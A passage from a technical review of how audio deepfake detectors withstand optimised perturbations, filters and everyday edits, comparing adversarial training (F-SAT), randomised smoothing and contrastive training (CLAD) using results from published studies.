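Proving that errors are unavoidable would require knowing how much P and Q overlap. A four-second clip has about 64,000 samples, and a test set will almost never contain the same waveform twice, so researchers can't measure the overlap by counting how often each waveform appears. They can look for indirect signs, such as very different detectors failing on the same clips even after training on large amounts of similarly manipulated speech. But those detectors may all have missed the same usable trace, especially if they share a pretrained network.

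The limit also depends on how much audio the detector receives. Suppose the best detector misclassifies 10% of four-second clips. If its errors on five clips from the same call were independent, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the clips in a real call share a synthesiser, a loudspeaker and a room, so the errors would be correlated and voting would help less.

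## Optimised perturbations and adversarial training

Replay and heavy processing can destroy the evidence a detector needs, but an optimised perturbation is usually far too quiet to do that. The traces of synthesis are still in the recording when the detector misclassifies it, so better training could in principle prevent the error.

### How gradients produce a perturbation

An attacker with the detector's parameters can compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows how the loss L would respond if each sample of the recording x changed slightly. Ordinary training computes the same kind of gradient for the network's weights.

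The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every sample by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a sample ends up more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit. Extra steps help the attacker because the gradient changes as the recording changes.

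Random noise of the same size is independent of the gradient, so by the √d argument its effects on the score mostly cancel, and training on it prepares a classifier poorly for this kind of attack. The harmful direction also shifts whenever training changes the weights, so perturbations that a developer computes once and stores soon become outdated.

### A search inside the training loop

Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as it goes. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as a min-max problem:

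min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. For each batch, the inner search holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find a damaging δ. The outer update then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ.

The search takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once forwards and once backwards, and a search with K steps adds K more forward and backward passes. Accuracy on unaltered data often falls too, as it did in the image experiments of Robey and colleagues. PGD also finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. If the training loss becomes low, the network may have become robust, or the search may have stopped finding damaging perturbations.

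### Adversarial training on high frequencies only

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, tried this on deepfake speech. They built a dataset of 1.3 million recordings to train RawNet3, a detector that takes in the raw waveform. They tested it on genuine speech and on fakes, including some from several sources missing from the training data.

RawNet3 relied heavily on high frequencies. When the researchers filtered out low frequencies, its accuracy began to drop sharply only once the cutoff reached about 4 kHz for genuine speech and about 6 kHz for fakes. People can hear the remaining frequencies, where "s" and "f" sounds have much of their energy, so the researchers' description of them as imperceptible is too strong. But speech is generally weak in that range, and people understand telephone calls without it.

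Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), limits the inner search to this range. It splits the recording into short windows and computes the magnitude and phase of each frequency in each window. It then perturbs only the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz, keeps the phases, and converts the result back into a waveform. The total loss is

L(clean) + 0.1·L(perturbed),

so the unaltered recording still dominates training. The search takes two steps, with a limit five times as large as the one in the tests.

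The table shows the percentages of genuine and fake recordings that each version classified correctly. "Augmentation" here means applying one or two randomly chosen distortions, each with a probability of 0.9. The attacks use two-step PGD with full access to the detector. The last column gives the average results for attacks on four frequency ranges.

| Training | Unaltered (genuine / fake) | Common distortions | Waveform attack | Frequency attack |
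|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 alone | 96.1 / 75.9 | 94.7 / 55.6 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 80.4 / 8.3 |
| Augmentation | 97.6 / 94.7 | 89.9 / 82.6 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 63.0 / 57.3 |
| Augmentation and waveform adversarial training | 94.7 / 82.5 | 88.1 / 77.2 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 15.2 |
| Augmentation and F-SAT | 97.5 / 96.4 | 94.8 / 83.0 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 91.5 |

The waveform perturbations were 58 dB quieter than the speech and the frequency perturbations 69 dB quieter. RawNet3 alone still missed more than 90% of the fakes under either attack.

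Adversarial training on raw waveforms failed. It lowered accuracy on unaltered fakes by 12 points compared with augmentation alone, and the detector caught only 12.4% of the fakes under a waveform attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform perturbations disturb too many useful features at once. But the network got worse at resisting the kind of attack it trained on, possibly because it was trained badly, so this is weak evidence against waveform training in general. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022), an earlier paper, had more success and reports greater robustness to many combinations of attacks, whether or not the attacker has access to the detector.

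The detector caught 96.4% of unaltered fakes when F-SAT perturbed only the 4–8 kHz range, but 81.8% when it perturbed everything from 0 to 8 kHz. Zhang and colleagues also tried perturbing the phases at high frequencies, and accuracy on unaltered recordings fell substantially.

Augmentation produced most of the improvement on fakes with common distortions. Adding F-SAT raised accuracy on these fakes by only 0.4 points, though it raised accuracy on distorted genuine speech by about five. Aliasing, which folds high frequencies into lower ones, remained the most damaging distortion. Training with F-SAT took eight days on an A100 graphics processor, compared with two days without adversarial training and 4.5 with the waveform version. The fourfold increase is about what one would expect from two search passes plus one pass each on the perturbed and clean batches.

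### What a longer search reveals

Augmentation alone, without any perturbations computed from gradients, seems to do surprisingly well in these tests. It raised the share of fakes caught under the waveform attack from 3.5% to 66.1%. But when the attacker takes five steps instead of two, with the same limit on perturbation size, that share falls to 42.4%, and accuracy on genuine speech falls from 74.7% to 34.4%.

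| Attack | Steps | Augmentation (genuine / fake) | Augmentation and F-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 2 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 90.2 / 88.0 |
| Waveform | 5 | 34.4 / 42.4 | 66.7 / 80.9 |
| 0–8 kHz | 2 | 38.5 / 42.9 | 87.0 / 86.3 |
| 0–8 kHz | 5 | 7.5 / 14.9 | 63.8 / 69.4 |
| 4–8 kHz | 2 | 72.9 / 61.3 | 96.7 / 94.6 |
| 4–8 kHz | 5 | 35.4 / 36.3 | 96.2 / 93.4 |

The augmented detector did worse than guessing against all three attacks when they ran for five steps. F-SAT resisted almost all perturbations in the frequency range it trained on, but misclassified about a third of the recordings when the attacker could also change frequencies below 4 kHz.

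An attacker who knew about the restriction would probably concentrate on the lower frequencies. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on lower frequencies generally did less damage than attacks on higher ones, but they do not report testing the F-SAT detector against an attack confined to frequencies below 4 kHz. The restriction may also be poorly suited to telephone fraud, because a traditional phone line removes everything above 4 kHz, including the features that F-SAT protects. Zhang and colleagues also found that low frequencies alone did not provide enough information to train an effective detector.

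Augmentation offers much better protection when the attacker doesn't have the detector. RawNet3 alone caught only 16 to 17% of fakes altered with waveform perturbations computed against a completely different model. With augmentation, it caught about 92%, and F-SAT raised this to 96%. But an attacker who has the same kind of model with different weights is nearly as dangerous as one who has the detector itself. Five-step waveform perturbations from such a model reduced the augmented detector's accuracy on fakes to 52.4%, compared with 42.4% for perturbations computed on the detector directly.

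### Twelve detectors under eight manipulations

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared a wider range of detectors, six that take waveforms as input and six that take spectrograms. They trained all twelve on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, then tested them on those three datasets plus ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake.

The next table gives the average area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random genuine recording scores higher than a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the detector's decision.

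| Manipulation | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Coarser quantisation | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

PGD almost reversed the waveform detectors' ranking of fake and genuine recordings. An AUC of 0.09 means that a fake was rated more likely to be genuine than a real recording 91% of the time. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool appear less damaging partly because they stop soon after the decision changes, while PGD keeps moving the score further in the wrong direction. For the spectrogram detectors, ordinary edits did nearly as much damage as optimised perturbations.

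Some of the manipulations were probably too strong to be realistic. Uddin and colleagues list pitch shifts of up to 12 semitones (an octave) and FGSM limits of up to 0.2. If samples range from −1 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation of 0.2 at every sample would be louder than most speech. The researchers measured audio quality only at mild settings, such as an FGSM limit of 0.001.

They then trained four of the best detectors on recordings manipulated with randomly chosen settings. Before this training, the detectors had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.89 on unaltered recordings, but PGD reduced their average AUCs to between 0.05 and 0.37. Afterwards, their AUCs across the manipulations were between 0.71 and 0.85, so the training recovered most of the loss.

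The recovery was uneven, though. One spectrogram detector had an AUC of 0.98 on unaltered WaveFake recordings before the training, but only 0.75 on the manipulated ones afterwards. On ASVspoof 5, three of the four detectors scored 0.61 or less, although they had been weak on that dataset from the start.

Uddin and colleagues do not report the results for each attack separately, so a good average could hide a failure against PGD. They also do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations against the retrained detectors. If they reused the old ones, the results show only that the detectors learned to resist perturbations computed before retraining.

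### Optimised filters in ASVspoof 5

A perturbation computed for one recording is impractical in a live call, because the attacker would need the whole recording in advance. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) instead optimised a filter that works on any recording from a given synthesiser. The attacker chooses the filter m to maximise the detector's total "genuine" score on s∗m over many fake recordings s, where ∗ is convolution. The filter needs only a few hundred coefficients, compared with 64,000 samples in a four-second clip.

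To preserve the speech, the researchers fixed the filter's central coefficient at 1, so the original signal always passed through. They optimised the filters on half of the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation fakes and tested them on the other half. The table shows the highest equal error rate (EER) across the filter lengths.

| Filter optimised against | EER of AASIST | EER of RawNet2 | EER of wav2vec 2.0 detector |
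|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71% | 3.29% | 1.01% |
| AASIST | 13.87% | 23.93% | 3.63% |
| RawNet2 | 2.35% | 21.95% | 1.83% |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 0.23% | 12.00% | 12.30% |

Each of the three detectors was vulnerable to filters made for it. The filters' effect on other detectors varied widely. Those made for AASIST were very effective against RawNet2, which shares its first layers, but those made for the wav2vec 2.0 detector made fakes easier for AASIST to detect.

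Longer filters add audible reverberation and can damage the imitated voice. When Panariello and colleagues combined each detector with a speaker verification system, a filter with 257 coefficients raised the combined EER from 1.23% to 11.21% for AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% for the wav2vec 2.0 detector. They think fooling the larger network required so much distortion that the fakes stopped sounding like the target speaker.

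*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to speaker verification. It filters the signal and its higher powers, as in the loudspeaker model from ASVspoof 2019. The filter is optimised for each speaker and synthesiser to make the fake's speaker representation as close as possible to the real person's. RawBoost uses the same kind of model and produces similar distortions, but it chooses the settings at random instead of optimising them.

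Malacopula increased the errors of all three speaker verification systems tested, including one not used in the optimisation. But it also reduced estimated speech quality from typical values of 3–4 to 1–2, on a scale from 1 to 5, and made the fakes easier for AASIST to detect in nearly every case. An attack on one part of a security system can therefore make the fake easier for another part to detect.

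*ASVspoof 5* lists 16 attacks in the evaluation set. Three apply the Malafide filter to a synthesiser's output, three apply the Malacopula filter and one applies both. The people who made the fakes could test them against stand-in detectors, including AASIST and RawNet2, but not against the competitors' systems.

The later overview of the results, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, reports that Malafide substantially raised the error cost among the better half of the entries that used only the official training data. Malacopula did less damage, as expected of a filter aimed at speaker verification. The top five entries in this group all used augmentation. For entries with pretrained networks, the gap between filtered and unfiltered fakes was much smaller, and the hardest attack was YourTTS, an unfiltered synthesiser.

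Results from 2026 are mixed but show rapid progress. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), the attacks that the system struggles to separate from genuine speech include six of the seven filtered ones. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* reports an equal error rate of 4.97% on one Malacopula attack, compared with 3.60% overall and 7.74% on unfiltered YourTTS.

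The best commercial detectors make very few errors on this test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% for four of them, and 0.14% for its own detector, ARCAS. If each of the 16 attacks supplied the same number of fakes, the seven filtered attacks supplied 44% of the total. Even if every fake that ARCAS accepted came from those seven attacks, it accepted only about 0.3% of the filtered fakes at the EER threshold.

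### Augmentation as part of a stronger defence

Augmentation can improve adversarial training. During adversarial training, networks often start to memorise their training examples, and their robustness on new examples falls even as the training loss improves. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reduced this problem on images by combining augmentation with averaging the network's weights during training. The augmentation helped because the inner search still supplied the damaging perturbations. The most useful augmentations pasted part of one image into another. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 60.07% of images correctly under optimised perturbations of up to 8/255, 2.93 percentage points better than the previous best without extra data.

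Developers can also use gradients to design augmented examples. In *Targeted Augmented Data for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024), Astrid, Ghorbel and Aouada perturbed genuine recordings until a detector was unsure about them, then added them to the training data as fakes. This concentrates training near the decision boundary, which random distortions rarely reach. The method improved two detectors' ability to recognise unfamiliar fakes, but this doesn't show how well it would protect against an attacker who optimises against the finished detector.

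*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) gives reason for caution about such gains. It re-evaluated five augmentation methods on images, varying how often each was applied. The newer methods, which their developers had proposed to improve robustness, made the networks less robust on their own and helped only when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations. The frequency of augmentation also had a large effect, so comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading.

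This doesn't contradict Rebuffi and colleagues, who used augmentation inside adversarial training. But it means a developer should test each component separately before crediting the new one with any improvement. In the F-SAT experiments, for example, every adversarially trained version in the main comparison also used augmentation, so the results don't show how well F-SAT would work without it.

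### A guarantee from random noise

Training on noise can lead to a mathematical guarantee if the detector also uses noise when it makes decisions. In randomised smoothing, the detector classifies many copies of a recording, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

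R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change that verdict. Here p₁ is the probability of the most common class under the noise, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

If σ is 0.01 and the detector classifies 99% of the noisy copies as fake, the certified radius is 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023. For a four-second clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the noise is 14 dB quieter than the speech, and the guarantee covers any perturbation at least 55 dB quieter than the speech. That would include perturbations as quiet as those in F-SAT's waveform test, however the attacker computed them.

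Noise training matters here because a detector trained without noisy speech will often give different labels to the noisy copies, which lowers p₁ and shrinks the radius. Training alone gives no guarantee, because the proof applies to the vote across the copies and not to a single run of the network.

The vote requires many runs of the classifier because the operator has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower bound. If all 1,000 copies receive the same verdict, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to about 3.8σ. Raising σ would also enlarge the radius if p₁ stayed high, but louder noise hides more of the evidence the classifier relies on.

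The guarantee also doesn't cover most everyday edits. Turning the volume down by 10% is barely noticeable, but it changes the example clip by a distance of about 1.3, more than 50 times the certified radius. The detector may well classify the quieter clip correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A certified detector still needs separate tests on fades, echoes and time stretching.

### Attacks designed for the defence

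Most defences have no such proof, so developers have to measure their strength by attacking them. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. If it first compresses the recording in a way that has no usable gradient, the attacker substitutes a similar operation that has one, or searches for an effective perturbation by trial and error.

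Without such a test, a failed attack is hard to interpret. The detector may be robust, or the defence may have made the gradient uninformative without removing the damaging perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recently published image defences and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated 13 more defences, even though many of their developers had tried to test them adaptively.

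The F-SAT results suggest that the attacks used in testing were too weak. RawNet3 alone accepted 96.1% of unaltered genuine recordings but 97.9% after a two-step attack intended to make it reject them, so the attack reduced errors. With five steps, the figure fell to 90.6%. F-SAT's own accuracy also fell sharply between two and five steps, and Zhang and colleagues report no longer searches, so its accuracy against a determined attacker could be well below the published figures. A better test would keep adding steps until the results stopped getting worse. It would also allow louder perturbations, since those tested were 58 dB quieter than the speech and an attacker could go well above that level before listeners would object.

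The ASVspoof 5 results are limited in a different way, because the dataset's filters are fixed and were optimised before today's detectors existed. An EER of 0.14% therefore shows that a detector can catch those filtered fakes, but not how well it would catch fakes made with a new Malafide filter optimised against it. Malafide's code is public, so a company with access to its own detector's gradients could run that test.

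## Contrastive training compared with augmentation on the same manipulations

Unlike adversarial training, which searches for damaging changes, contrastive training uses random changes, as augmentation does. It also trains the network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same recording. Wu and colleagues built CLAD on this idea and compared it with augmentation, using the same network (AASIST) and the same manipulations for both.

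### Volume, noise and fading against four detectors

Before training anything, they attacked four published detectors: RawNet2, AASIST, Res-TSSDNet and SAMO. Each ran with the weights its developers had released. Res-TSSDNet, like RawNet2 and AASIST, takes in the raw waveform. SAMO combines AASIST's architecture with a training loss that groups genuine speech around a reference point for each speaker. The table shows the false acceptance rate (FAR) on ASVspoof 2019 fakes, with each detector's threshold fixed on unaltered recordings.

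| Change to the fakes | RawNet2 | Res-TSSDNet | SAMO | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 1.63% | 1.09% | 0.83% |
| Volume cut to one tenth | 36.62% | 10.11% | 7.67% | 9.12% |
| White noise 15 dB below the speech | 18.00% | 51.28% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Half-sine fade | 30.42% | 11.55% | 28.24% | 31.22% |

White noise made Res-TSSDNet accept half of the fakes, but AASIST accepted fewer than it did without the noise. The half-sine fade worked against all four detectors. It raises the volume smoothly from zero to full over the first half of the clip and lowers it again over the second half.

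The rate at which detectors accepted fakes depended heavily on the shape of the fade. AASIST accepted 31.22% of the fakes with a half-sine fade, 23.53% with an exponential one, 9.63% with a linear one, 3.83% with a quarter-sine one and 1.23% with a logarithmic one. The other three detectors had different rates, but the order of the shapes was the same. Shapes that leave the ends of the clip quieter had higher acceptance rates. In PyTorch, the software library that Wu and colleagues used, a tenth of the way into the fade the clip is at about 2% of full volume for the half-sine, 5% for the exponential, 10% for the linear, 16% for the quarter-sine and 30% for the logarithmic. Near-silent ends may make a fake resemble the genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019, which have longer silences.

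Results for pairs of manipulations fit this explanation, at least for AASIST. It accepted 15.51% of the fakes when white noise was added before the half-sine fade, but only 0.96% when the fade came first and the noise filled the quiet ends. The order made much less difference to SAMO, which accepted 21.48% with the noise first and 16.96% with the fade first, so quiet ends can't fully explain the results.

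Some detectors did far worse against pairs of manipulations than against single ones. RawNet2 accepted 86.47% of fakes that were both quiet and noisy, more than the sum of its rates for fakes that were only quiet and fakes that were only noisy.

### How CLAD learns from pairs of copies

CLAD's encoder is AASIST without its final layer. It turns a recording into a vector of 160 features. Training goes through these steps:

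1. The training program applies randomly chosen manipulations to a recording twice, which gives two different altered copies.
2. One network, the query encoder, turns the first copy into a vector q. A second network with the same design, the key encoder, turns the other copy into a vector k⁺.
3. The program compares q with k⁺ and with a queue of 6,144 vectors from earlier recordings, called negatives.
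4. It adjusts the query encoder to make q more similar to k⁺ than to the negatives. The key encoder's weights then move 0.1% of the way towards the query encoder's, so they change slowly and the vectors in the queue remain comparable.
5. The new key vectors join the queue and the oldest ones leave.
6. After 150 passes through the data, the researchers add one linear layer to the query encoder and train for 10 more passes with the ordinary classification loss.

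The queue holds about a quarter as many vectors as there are training recordings. Wu and colleagues kept it this short because a longer queue would fill with copies of the same recordings, and the program would then push apart vectors that should be similar.

The contrastive loss for one recording is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity between q and k⁺, and sⱼ is the similarity between q and the j-th negative. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ, set to 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity.

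Suppose all 6,144 negatives have a similarity of 0.1. Each contributes exp(0.1/0.07), or about 4.2, for a total of about 25,600. If the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, their term is about 384,000 and the loss is about 0.06. If the similarity falls to 0.5, the term shrinks to about 1,270 and the loss rises to about 3.1. The copies are still far more alike than unrelated recordings, but the loss is nearly 50 times as large.

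This loss doesn't use the labels, so it pushes each new genuine recording away from all the genuine recordings in the queue. A typical queue contains about 600 of them, since about 10% of the training recordings are genuine. Pushing them apart works against a detector that has to put all genuine speech in one class.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a length loss, which does use the labels. For a genuine recording, it is 9 times the length of q. For a fake, it is 4 minus the length of q, or zero if q is longer than 4. Genuine recordings therefore cluster around the origin, while fakes stay at a distance and can point in different directions, on the assumption that genuine recordings resemble one another more than fakes from different synthesisers do. The factor of 9 roughly makes up for the small share of genuine recordings in the training data. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus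 twice the length loss.

### Shifts that the classification loss ignores

With two classes, the final layer's decision depends on only one direction in the 160-dimensional representation. A manipulation can move the vector any distance in the other 159 dimensions without changing the classification loss.

Even along the direction that affects the classifier's decision, the classification loss changes little once the classifier is confident. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the correct label are 10 for an unaltered fake and 5 for an altered copy. The loss rises only from 0.00005 to 0.007, so training does little to undo the shift. If a stronger version of the same edit moves the score twice as far, the log-odds fall to zero and the classifier rates both labels as equally likely.

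The contrastive loss can penalise such a shift before it causes an error, but it also penalises shifts that would never cause one, so some of the network's capacity may go into removing harmless variation. Because it depends only on the angle between the vectors, it does not penalise changes in their length, which the length loss uses to separate the classes. The length loss can correct those changes because it also applies to altered copies.

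### Augmentation alone, each loss alone, and both losses

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the AASIST network with all the manipulations. The first used only augmentation and the ordinary classification loss. The second added the contrastive loss, the third added the length loss instead, and the fourth, CLAD, added both. The tests covered 33 settings of the manipulations. The averages in the table are calculated from the published rates, and every column shows the FAR.

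| Training | Unaltered | White noise at 20 dB | Half volume | Half-sine fade | Average of 33 settings | Worst of 33 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released AASIST | 0.83% | 0.13% | 1.49% | 31.22% | 2.8% | 31.22% |
| Augmentation alone | 3.02% | 0.71% | 4.80% | 11.47% | 2.7% | 11.47% |
| With contrastive loss | 4.36% | 4.20% | 1.09% | 1.95% | 2.8% | 5.89% |
| With length loss | 2.00% | 4.17% | 13.87% | 4.43% | 5.0% | 13.87% |
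| With both losses (CLAD) | 1.11% | 0.52% | 0.70% | 0.81% | 0.7% | 1.63% |

The first three rows have almost the same average but very different worst cases. Augmentation cut the worst FAR by nearly two thirds, and the contrastive loss then halved what remained. But each step also raised the error on unaltered recordings, so neither version was better overall.

Contrastive loss alone did better than augmentation alone in only 8 of the 33 settings, all of them edits that change loudness (both volume changes and six of the seven fades). It did worse on every kind of noise, echo, time stretching, time shifting and resampling. Its worst result, 5.89%, was on fakes with the sound of a ticking clock.

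Manipulations changed the contrastive version's results less, though. Its worst FAR was 1.4 times its FAR on unaltered fakes, compared with 3.8 times for augmentation alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the contrastive version's high error before manipulation to its lack of label information. Used alone, the length loss lowered the error on unaltered recordings to 2.00% but left the detector very sensitive to some manipulations. With both losses, the detector was more accurate than with either one, and more stable than with the length loss alone. The large improvement over augmentation came from combining the losses, so it can't be attributed to contrastive learning alone.

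Other differences may also have contributed. CLAD trained for 150 passes and then 10 more, but Wu and colleagues don't say how long they trained the augmented version. Augmentation more than tripled the error on unaltered recordings, whereas in DeePen it lowered accuracy on unedited clips by only 0.3 points, so a better-tuned augmented AASIST might have compared better with CLAD. Wu and colleagues also give only one result for each version and don't show how much results vary between training runs. Chance could easily account for some of the small differences in the table, though probably not for the drop from 11.47% to 0.81% on the half-sine fade.

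The researchers altered only the fakes, so the tables don't show how often CLAD would reject edited genuine speech. In DeePen, augmentation helped most with that kind of speech.

The contrastive method was also tested with RawNet2 and Res-TSSDNet as encoders. The worst FAR fell from 36.62% for the released RawNet2 to 8.23%, and from 51.28% for the released Res-TSSDNet to 3.87%. The method is therefore useful for more than one architecture, but neither network had an augmentation-only version for comparison.

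### Manipulations left out of training

To test CLAD on unfamiliar manipulations, Wu and colleagues trained eight more versions of it, each with one type of manipulation left out. The table compares these versions with the released AASIST and with CLAD trained on every type.

| Missing from training | Tested on | Released AASIST | CLAD without this type | CLAD with all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
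| Volume | One tenth volume | 9.12% | 7.39% | 0.06% |
| Fading | Half-sine fade | 31.22% | 6.19% | 0.81% |
| Resampling | 17 kHz | 1.25% | 3.04% | 1.63% |
| White noise | 15 dB | 0.07% | 1.12% | 0.12% |
| Environmental noise | Rain | 0.10% | 0.59% | 0.23% |
| Time shifting | 16,000 samples | 0.75% | 0.87% | 0.93% |
| Echo | Mild echo | 0.23% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| Time stretching | 0.9 times the length | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

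CLAD had never trained on fades, but it accepted only 6.19% of the faded fakes, while the augmentation-only version, which had trained on them, accepted 11.47%. CLAD's training on volume changes may have helped, since a fade is a volume change that varies over time. Training on fades didn't help nearly as much with volume changes. The version that trained on fades but not on volume changes accepted 7.39% of the quiet fakes, not much better than the released AASIST.

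The other six tests are weak evidence of how well CLAD handles unfamiliar attacks, because the released AASIST already accepted at most 1.25% of the fakes in them. CLAD did slightly worse than AASIST in five of these tests and equally well in the sixth. Wu and colleagues expect CLAD to perform well against most unknown manipulations, but only the fading test strongly supports this. They didn't train augmentation-only versions with one manipulation type left out, so it is unclear how much of the transfer comes from CLAD's losses and how much from training on the other manipulations.

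A much simpler remedy for volume changes is to divide every recording by its peak level before the detector analyses it. A recording x and a quieter copy 0.1x then become identical, apart from rounding. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. Dividing by the peak does not undo a fade, which changes how loud one part of a recording is relative to another.

### Random pairs and repeated attempts

Contrastive training still averages its loss over random draws, and nothing in it searches for the pair of manipulations with the largest shift.

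In the earlier numerical example, a pair of copies had a loss of about 0.06 at a similarity of 0.9 and about 3.1 at 0.5. If 2% of the pairs have the lower similarity, they account for about half of the average loss, and training will probably reduce those shifts. If only 0.1% do, they account for about 5%. A rare but damaging setting can therefore have as little influence on contrastive training as on augmentation. The advantage of contrastive training is that it reduces shifts that haven't yet caused errors, which may help with a stronger setting or a related edit.

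An attacker could also try all 33 settings on each fake and keep any version that passes. Against CLAD, the success rate would be at least 1.63%, the rate for the most effective single setting. It could be as high as 21.5%, the sum of the 33 rates, if no two settings worked on the same fake. For augmentation alone, the same calculation gives 11.47% to 90.7%. CLAD would do better unless its failures were spread across many fakes and the augmented version's were concentrated in a few.

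Wu and colleagues describe one-off edits as easier to carry out and more realistic, and they did not test CLAD against optimised perturbations or an adaptive attack. An attacker with the encoder's weights could compute a perturbation that moves a fake clip's vector towards the cluster of genuine clips. There is no particular reason to expect that training on random echoes and fades would help CLAD resist it.

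### CLAD on newer fakes in two languages

The CLAD experiments used only speech from ASVspoof 2019, including in the version Wu and colleagues published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2026. They left out ASVspoof 2021 because existing detectors already did poorly on it, which would have hidden the effect of the manipulations. Yan, Zhao and Wang (2024) ran an independent test in *VoiceWukong*, using fakes from 34 newer speech generators, 19 of them commercial. They applied six kinds of manipulation to both genuine and fake speech, in English and Chinese.

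CLAD's equal error rate (EER) over the whole English set was 20.00%, compared with 28.16% for AASIST and 23.48% for a RawNet2 trained with RawBoost. Only the wav2vec 2.0 detector did better, at 13.50%. In Chinese, which none of the detectors had in their labelled training data, CLAD's EER was 33.05%, much better than AASIST's 51.88% but worse than the RawBoost-trained RawNet2's 26.55%.

The next table shows accuracy on selected English recordings, with each detector's threshold fixed at its EER point for the whole English set.

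| Manipulation | AASIST | RawNet2 with RawBoost | CLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| Half volume | 79.2% | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Time stretch, 0.9 | 62.9% | 81.0% | 84.2% |
| Linear fade, 30% at each end | 75.5% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Logarithmic fade, 30% at each end | 62.3% | 64.7% | 71.5% |
| White noise at 15 dB | 55.9% | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| Outdoor and urban noise at 15 dB | 62.8% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
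| Replay | 63.4% | 60.1% | 64.8% |

CLAD also stayed stable under volume changes, time stretching and linear fades on the new fakes. It was much less robust to other manipulations it had trained on. White noise lowered its accuracy by 8 points and outdoor noise by 20, and it did worse than the RawBoost-trained detector on outdoor noise. It had not trained on replay, and it accepted 44% of replayed fakes in English and 78% in Chinese.

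The logarithmic fade was the most damaging shape in these tests but the mildest in the original CLAD experiments. The two studies probably used different curves under the same name. If so, CLAD's 14-point drop came from a fade shape it had not trained on, although it had trained on five others.

The absolute figures are probably too pessimistic. Yan and colleagues converted all recordings to 22,050 samples per second and kept each detector's usual input length in samples. A detector trained on 16,000 samples per second would receive speech at about 73% of its normal speed, with a lower pitch. Their resampling test went up to 44,100 samples per second, where CLAD's accuracy dropped to 57.9%. An ordinary service would convert the audio back to 16,000 first, so that drop is weak evidence of what an attack could do. Comparing the detectors is still useful because all those in the table had the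 same disadvantage.

Many recent speech generators produce sound with neural codecs. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that CLAD and RawBoost deal with distortions added after synthesis. A codec inside the generator instead changes the traces of synthesis themselves, and CLAD's experiments did not cover that.

### Later uses of contrastive and consistency losses

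Several later detectors change what the loss compares. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the contrastive loss pulls together any two recordings with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. This avoids CLAD's problem of pushing genuine recordings away from one another, but it pulls together fakes from different synthesisers, which may have little in common.

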